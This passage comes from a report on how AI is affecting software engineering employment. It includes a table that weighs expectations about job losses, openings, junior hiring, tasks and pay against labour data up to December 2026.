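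Employed engineers notice a hiring freeze when they want to leave. In the ADP data, departures have fallen along with hiring, perhaps partly because people with jobs have fewer places to go. An engineer who stays for that reason has kept her job, as she predicted, but she can no longer use a rival offer to ask for a raise.

### Expectations and evidence up to December 2026

Giray and colleagues' statement about "available" jobs could refer to all software jobs or only to vacancies. The total number of software jobs has not fallen, but the evidence on hiring supports the statement if it refers to vacancies. The table therefore shows the two readings separately.

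| Expectation | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers lose existing roles to AI | US software developers up 2% from May 2024 to May 2025; in US payroll data to June 2026, departures from AI-exposed jobs fell; no effect on hours in Denmark after two years | Contradicted so far, but too early for 2030 |
| Fewer software jobs in total | US coder employment still growing in early 2026, but about 3 points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT (Crane and Soto) | Too early |
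| Fewer openings | Official US projection of yearly openings for developers and testers cut from 129,200 to 106,100; US white-collar jobs 1.5 million below trend in November 2026 (Irwin and Brown) | Supported, with AI's share unknown |
| Harder entry for juniors | US employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs 19% short of keeping pace by June 2026 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Supported, with the cause disputed |
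| Changed tasks | New AI-related tasks widespread in exposed Danish occupations by March 2026 (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Supported |
| Lower pay | Median pay of US software developers up 2.2% in the year to May 2025, against 3.0% for all workers (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Contradicted so far for salaries; too early for bonuses and shares |
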